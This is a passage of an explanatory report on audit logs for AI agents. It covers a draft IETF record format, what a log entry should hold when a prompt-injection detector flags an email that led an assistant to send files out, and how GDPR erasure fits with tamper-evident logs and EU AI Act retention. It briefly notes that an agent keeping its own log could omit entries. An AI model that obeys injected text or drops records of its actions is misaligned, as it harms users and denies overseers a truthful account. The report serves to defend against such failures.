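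An agency could satisfy the cryptographic enhancement by signing its logs with its own key, since the enhancement doesn't require an outside anchor. This fits the control's purpose because an agency mainly needs to protect its records from intruders and individual employees, not to convince an opponent in a dispute.

### A draft format for agents' audit records

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording what agents do. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures and timestamps from an outside authority are optional.

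The second version, dated 19 August 2026, adds a field showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A refusal must be recorded before the action would have run, because a later entry can't prove that anything blocked the action. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and a second record of the result. It also recommends that separate software write the log in deployments with stronger identity checks, since an agent that keeps its own records could omit some.

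Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, not a standard. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews or replaces it. The IETF's status page listed the first version, from March, as an individual's document with no assigned route to publication. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise the proposal for lacking compact proofs, a way to disclose selected entries and an evaluation.

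Its account of EU law also needs checking against the Act. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, although the EU had postponed them in July. It also cites Article 12 for a requirement to follow recognised standards, which the article doesn't contain, and for the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which is in Articles 19 and 26.

Other proposals compete with Sharif's format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format that includes the messages exchanged, whereas Sharif's permits only hashes of inputs and outputs. A third draft on the IETF's site focuses on linking a user's intent to the permissions agents pass to one another. An operator that chooses a format now will probably have to convert its records later.

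### What a record of a detected threat should contain

These rules cover logging in general, so an operator has to decide what to record when a detector flags something. Sharif's draft lists reasons for refusing an action, but they concern identity, permissions and repeated requests. An operator would have to add its own reason code for a suspected injection.

Suppose the email assistant's detector flags the stranger's message while running in detect-only mode. A useful record would contain the following:

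| Item | In the email example | What it tells a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:19, when the check ran | Whether the check came before the files left |
| Source of the content | An outside email, fetched by the mail tool, with its hash | Where the attack came from, and who else received it |
| Detector and policy version | Detector 4.2, policy 17 | Which software and rules produced the result |
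| Score and threshold | 0.91, with a threshold of 0.80 | Whether the case was borderline |
| Decision | Suspected injection | What the detector concluded |
| Action taken | None, because of detect-only mode | Whether the defence stopped anything |
| Human approval | Nobody was asked | Who accepted the risk, if anyone |

The decision and the action need separate log entries, like the "detected" and "filtered" fields in Prompt Shields, because the two can differ, as they do here.

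Version numbers matter because operators update detectors and rules. An investigator who runs the same message through a newer detector may get a different score and wrongly conclude that the original record is false. A version number can also be wrong if someone edits the rules without changing it. Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI avoids this by identifying each policy with a hash of its source text and applying exactly the text it hashed. An investigator with a saved copy of the policy can then confirm which rules were in force.

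The approval entry should identify the person and what the software showed them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't meet Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. This reading is stricter than Article 12's wording requires, but an investigator needs to know if a user approved an email after seeing only the words "send message?". Beshane makes the related point that an operator can't satisfy the Act's separate rules on human oversight by logging alone.

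The log should also contain a short entry for each check that found nothing. Otherwise, an investigator can't distinguish a message the detector cleared from one it never examined. The file access missing from Copilot's audit logs was a similar problem. Attack text in the log is still untrusted input for any AI model that later reads it, including one that summarises incidents for security staff.

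### Personal data in a permanent log

Investigating the theft may require the stranger's message, the model's full input and the stolen files. A log that held all this for every user would contain medical letters, tax returns, passwords and messages from people who have never used the assistant. It would be a valuable target for thieves, and the hash chain used to detect tampering would also make entries hard to delete.

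Recording only hashes avoids most of this but loses evidence. Investigators can use a hash to check that a message someone produces later is the one the assistant read, but they can't recover the text from it if every copy is gone. Keeping the text of only flagged messages loses the text of attacks the detector missed, which investigators need most.

The usual answer is to separate the content from the log:

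1. The software encrypts each message with its own key and stores it in an ordinary database.
2. It puts a hash of the message in the tamper-evident log, along with the time and the detector's verdict.
3. An authorised investigator gets the key for one message, decrypts it and checks it against the hash.
4. To erase the message, the operator destroys the key. Copies in backups become unreadable too, and the hashes in the log still match one another.

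The last step works only if nobody can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, derives each message's key from a batch key, which is itself derived from a master secret. Destroying one event's key therefore doesn't erase the event, because the operator can calculate the key again. An operator using this design would have to delete the encrypted message itself, including from backups, or switch to independent random keys.

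Hashes can also reveal short or predictable content, as Beshane warns. If a company sends a standard message in which only a four-digit code varies, anyone with the hash can hash all 10,000 versions to find the match. Adding a different long random value to each message before hashing prevents this, provided the operator destroys that value along with the key. However, identical attack emails would then have different hashes, so the operator couldn't use the log to find everyone who received one. Using a single secret value for the whole company would keep those hashes identical, but the company could still test guesses.

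Sharif's draft erases a record by replacing it with a marker that keeps the original record's hash, so that software checking the chain can accept the break. An insider could therefore replace an incriminating record with a marker that gives a privacy request as the reason, and the chain would still pass the check. Requiring a second person to approve each erasure, and logging the approval as a new entry, would make this harder.

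### Whether destroying the key counts as erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Sharif describes the draft's markers as compatible with this right, but this is not a regulator's view, and the law is unsettled on three points.

The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so it is unclear whether encrypted data without a key count as erased. France's data protection authority, CNIL, considered a similar technique for blockchains in 2018. It concluded that making data practically inaccessible comes close to the effect of erasure, though in most cases the data still exist. It left open whether the two are legally equivalent. If someone later broke the encryption, surviving copies would become readable again.

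It is also uncertain whether the remaining hash is personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of direct identifiers can be personal data for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the person. An outside witness who holds only the log's latest hash probably can't identify anyone. The email company may well be able to, since its log links the message's hash to a time and a user's account.

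The third difficulty is that the two laws refer to each other. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation, and the AI Act's six-month minimum appears to be such an obligation. But Articles 19 and 26 make that minimum subject to other law, particularly data protection law, and the 2026 amendment repeats that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, with narrow exceptions. The privacy site datenschutz notizen treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, which is a reasonable reading for high-risk systems. The operator of an ordinary email assistant has no such duty, so it would need another ground for refusing erasure, such as a pending legal claim.

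These questions matter less if the operator keeps less data. It could identify users in the log by random codes, store the table that links codes to names separately, and delete both the encrypted messages and their keys on a fixed date. But an investigator who learns of an attack after that date will have the hashes and verdicts, not the messages.
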